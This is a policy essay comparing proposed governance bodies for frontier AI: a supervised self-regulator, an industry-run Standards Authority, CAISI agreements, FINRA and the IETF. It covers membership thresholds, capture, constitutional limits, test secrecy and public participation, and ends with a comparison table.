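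Thomas had already proposed a supervised self-regulator in April, and Google had adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. Days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a frontier AI regulator that would report to the SEC.

Nobody yet knows how long a good test of a frontier model takes or which tests predict harm. If review starts as voluntary, the reviewing body can learn this from willing developers before review becomes mandatory. Developers also have a reason to take part early, because those who do will influence the rules that later apply to everyone.

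That reason holds only if they believe the second stage will come. If Congress had fixed a date for compulsory review, a developer that stayed out would give up its say in rules it would soon have to obey. Without a date, it gives up nothing and can release its models while its rivals wait for test results. Thomas acknowledges that only a statute could compel membership, and in September Trump still opposed federal legislation while Congress was at an impasse. Of Hassabis's two stages, only the first could begin without them.

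Thomas specifies much of what the shorter proposals leave open. His threshold for membership would be training a model with at least 10^26 arithmetic operations, a level he says only a handful of models on the market exceed. He concedes that this measures the scale of training rather than danger. A company with a more efficient training method could build a dangerous model below the threshold, so he wants to replace this threshold with one based on what a model can do. The supervisor would control the threshold, because members would otherwise set it to suit themselves.

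He also proposes a remedy for long delays like those in the EU's standards for high-risk AI. The supervisor could ask the body for a rule on a named subject by a deadline, and write the rule itself if the body produced nothing adequate. Developers who didn't want officials drafting their rules would then have a reason to finish on time.

Staff would examine developers' practices from the choice of data to monitoring after release. Models meant only for a company's own employees would also have to pass the safety tests. That would cover the summer's break-ins, which happened during testing.

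Open-weight models would stay outside the body. Thomas proposes that the supervisor keep a register of models that have passed publicly funded tests. American companies could deploy only models on the register, and would have to attest that they had not retrained them to weaken safeguards. The duty would fall on the hospital or software firm that runs the model, since a foreign publisher has no reason to comply. The scheme would probably work on such firms, but it would do very little about someone who downloads the weights to a private machine. Thomas accepts that it would reach business use better than individual use.

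### A Standards Authority without a government

The supervised version stalled in Washington. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李, summarising reporting by the news site The Information in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to open opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang. The White House reportedly told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further.

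Within days Zuckerberg had drafted the Joint Commitment and Huang was helping him find signatures. Two reported opponents of a public-private regulator therefore shaped the voluntary text that the president signed, though this doesn't prove that they meant it to keep a regulator away.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went on with a body of their own. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on one, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* added that it would have no government oversight. The working name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The details come from unnamed people familiar with the plan, and they may have changed since. As 李 relays them, the Standards Authority would

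- support testing by third parties before a model's release,
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents,
- spell out what laboratories must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made, and
- certify outside auditors.

The signatories of the Joint Commitment have to hire auditors by the end of December, but nobody has yet defined what qualifies a person to audit a frontier model. The Appia Foundation's specifications for assessing AI products overlap with some of this work. A common format for incident reports is largely a coordination standard, so developers might adopt it without pressure.

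The working group had not decided whether the Standards Authority should run tests itself. CAISI already does so, but some members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complicated models and wanted to supplement its tests. The candidates under discussion to lead the Authority included Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump's White House on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran Biden's science office. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the founder of the evaluator METR. Some of these people had not been approached.

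Penalties are the largest omission, since reports of the plan do not describe any enforcement powers. This makes the comparison with FINRA loose. FINRA's rules bind brokers because they cannot work without belonging to it, whereas a developer could leave the Standards Authority and continue selling its models.

Membership was also unsettled. The group did not expect to assess Meta or most developers of open models in the first round, though it might do so later if their models reached a threshold set by the Standards Authority. If open-weight developers stay out, the rules won't cover the one kind of release that nobody can undo. If they join after the founders have written the threshold, companies that sell access to models will have decided what competitors that give theirs away must do. Some people in the industry already fear a barrier to entry, according to 李. The obvious remedy is to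 bring open-weight developers into the drafting now, before the threshold is set, but the reported plan shows no sign of this.

The companies hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In early December there was no confirmed launch.

### Capture, and Thomas's safeguards

An industry body for frontier AI would be easier to capture than FINRA, which has about 3,000 member firms. It would start with perhaps half a dozen members, and each would have more bargaining power because there would be so few.

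Thomas proposes several protections. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect their governors jointly, so no company would own a seat. The supervisor could write rules itself. A charge on companies that sell computing power would provide the funding, so no single developer would pay for its own oversight.

The protections are sensible, but two are weaker than they look. Much of the charge would fall on cloud providers that have their own stakes in frontier AI. And because Thomas wants governors whom both sides respect, his plan requires an independent governor to have majority support from the industry governors as well as from the existing independent ones. If there were ten industry governors, five could block a candidate, and a critic of the industry might never be appointed. The independent governors could also block candidates friendly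 to the industry, so the board would probably be made up of moderates. Such a board may be good enough for settling disputes over test procedures, but it is less reassuring if the question is whether the industry as a whole is moving too fast.

Thomas also expects members to want their rivals examined, because any rule costs some firms more than others. This is plausible for a rule on securing model weights, for example, where one company may have spent far more than another, but less so for waiting periods and capability thresholds, where every large developer saves money if the rule is loose.

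Thomas's stronger argument is that the alternatives have the same weakness. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, as he reads it, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so an ordinary regulator would follow the politics of the day, while a private board that only its own members can remove would not. This argument gives almost no support to the Standards Authority as reported, because it has no supervisor that could step in and nobody has announced who would appoint or remove its board.

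### The constitutional limit on private power

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts limit how far the government can hand its powers to a private organisation, which has to work under a government agency's authority. In 1936, in *Carter v. Carter Coal*, the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers, with the miners, set hours and wages for everyone else in the industry. Four years later it accepted a revised coal law under which private boards proposed prices and a government commission approved them.

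Recent cases have tested how close the supervision must be. Congress created a private authority for horse racing in 2020, and a federal appeals court ruled against it in 2022 because the Federal Trade Commission could not change its rules. Congress then gave the commission that power. Appeals courts later disagreed about whether the authority could also enforce the rules, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told them to reconsider. In 2024, an appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the brokerage Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

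An AI law could satisfy the courts on rulemaking by requiring the supervisor to approve each rule and letting it make changes. Thomas would limit those changes to the body's assigned subjects, to keep politicians from taking over the drafting. Enforcement is harder. If the body can't impose its harshest penalty until an agency has reviewed the penalty, a developer could publish weights during the review. The statute itself would therefore have to forbid release until a model had been cleared, so that a delay in the review kept the weights private.

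The objection doesn't apply to the Standards Authority, because the government would delegate nothing to it. That is one attraction of doing without the state, but it also means that no one would have to obey the Authority's rules. If its members tried to punish outsiders together, they would face problems under competition law.

### Secrecy

Publishing a detailed test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent gives poisoners useful information. Developers could also train a model to pass a test they had seen. Some tests draw on classified information, which is why Thomas would require security clearances for sensitive examinations. In testing, at least, no frontier AI body can be as open as the IETF.

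The security argument justifies keeping the contents of tests secret, but not the rest of the process. A body could publish which models it had examined, who did the work and for how long, what kinds of ability it looked for, and whether a developer released a model against its advice. Certificate authorities, for example, keep their keys secret but still have to record their certificates in public logs. Independent governors with clearances could review the remaining material on the public's behalf, which would be better than no independent review. The secrecy around the August framework goes much further than security requires, unless its text is more sensitive than its purpose suggests.

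### Leaving out the public

Defenders of the Washington arrangements can point out that elected politicians were present, that the subject is technical, and that the summer's break-ins required a fast response. An open process might not have produced a first draft until 2028. AIPREF, for example, has spent nearly two years on a vocabulary for web crawlers.

There was no consultation, and the need for speed doesn't explain why. The companies signed on 29 September and have until 31 January to set minimum standards for their controls. The White House could have taken comments for a month in that time and still met the deadline. The EU's experts took comments on three drafts of their code of practice and still finished it in about ten months.

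Foreigners are in an even weaker position, because releases affect them too but they generally have no right to comment. Thomas would bind foreign developers without giving them votes, and defends this as the usual practice. Foreign companies that list their shares in New York, for example, follow rules they had no part in writing. The comparison fits developers, who choose to enter the American market, but not a hospital in Nairobi that an attacker breaks into with the help of an American model.

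### The arrangements against the five questions

In the table, the answers for Hassabis's body and the Standards Authority rest on proposals and press reports, as neither exists yet.

| Arrangement | Could those affected take part? | Were objections answered? | Does the rule work? | Can a party refuse or appeal? | Who holds the body to account? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | No. Only the agency and the developer take part | Unknown. They discuss results in private | Partly. Experts test real models, but can't stop a release | Developers can refuse. Outsiders have no appeal | Commerce Department and Congress, through ordinary oversight |
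| June order and August framework | No. The framework is secret | Unknown. Critics have no text to object to | Unknown. Nobody outside can see the results | Refusal is legal, but Fable 5 shows it could be risky | The president. Others lack the information |
| Joint Commitment and December deadlines | No. Executives and officials settled the text | No public record of any | Too early to tell. The first deadline is 31 December | Yes. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign | The task force asks for progress but has announced no penalty |
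| Dumfries House Principles | Only those invited | No public record of any | Doubtful. A breach costs only reputation | Yes. Signing is voluntary | Nobody, beyond press and public opinion |
| FINRA | Partly. Anyone can comment on rules, and public governors have a majority | Mostly. The SEC reviews comments before it approves a rule | Partly. It can expel firms, but it missed Madoff | Brokers can't refuse to join, but can appeal to the SEC and courts | The SEC and the courts |
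| Hassabis's supervised body | Depends on who gets seats on the board | Depends on the supervisor's procedure | Untested. Mandatory review would supply the missing penalty | Developers could refuse at first, but not later | A federal agency |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Not so far. Three large developers are planning it | Unknown. The working group meets in private | Untested. No enforcement powers reported | Yes. No law would compel a developer to join | Its founders, as far as anyone knows |
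| IETF | Partly. Anyone can join, but few can afford the time | Mostly. The archive is public, though the chairs withheld their reasoning on ML-KEM | Yes for protocols. Much less for rules that ask firms to give something up | Yes. Adoption is voluntary and appeals are formal, but avoiding a common protocol is costly | Its participants, who can start proceedings to remove leaders. No outside body can |
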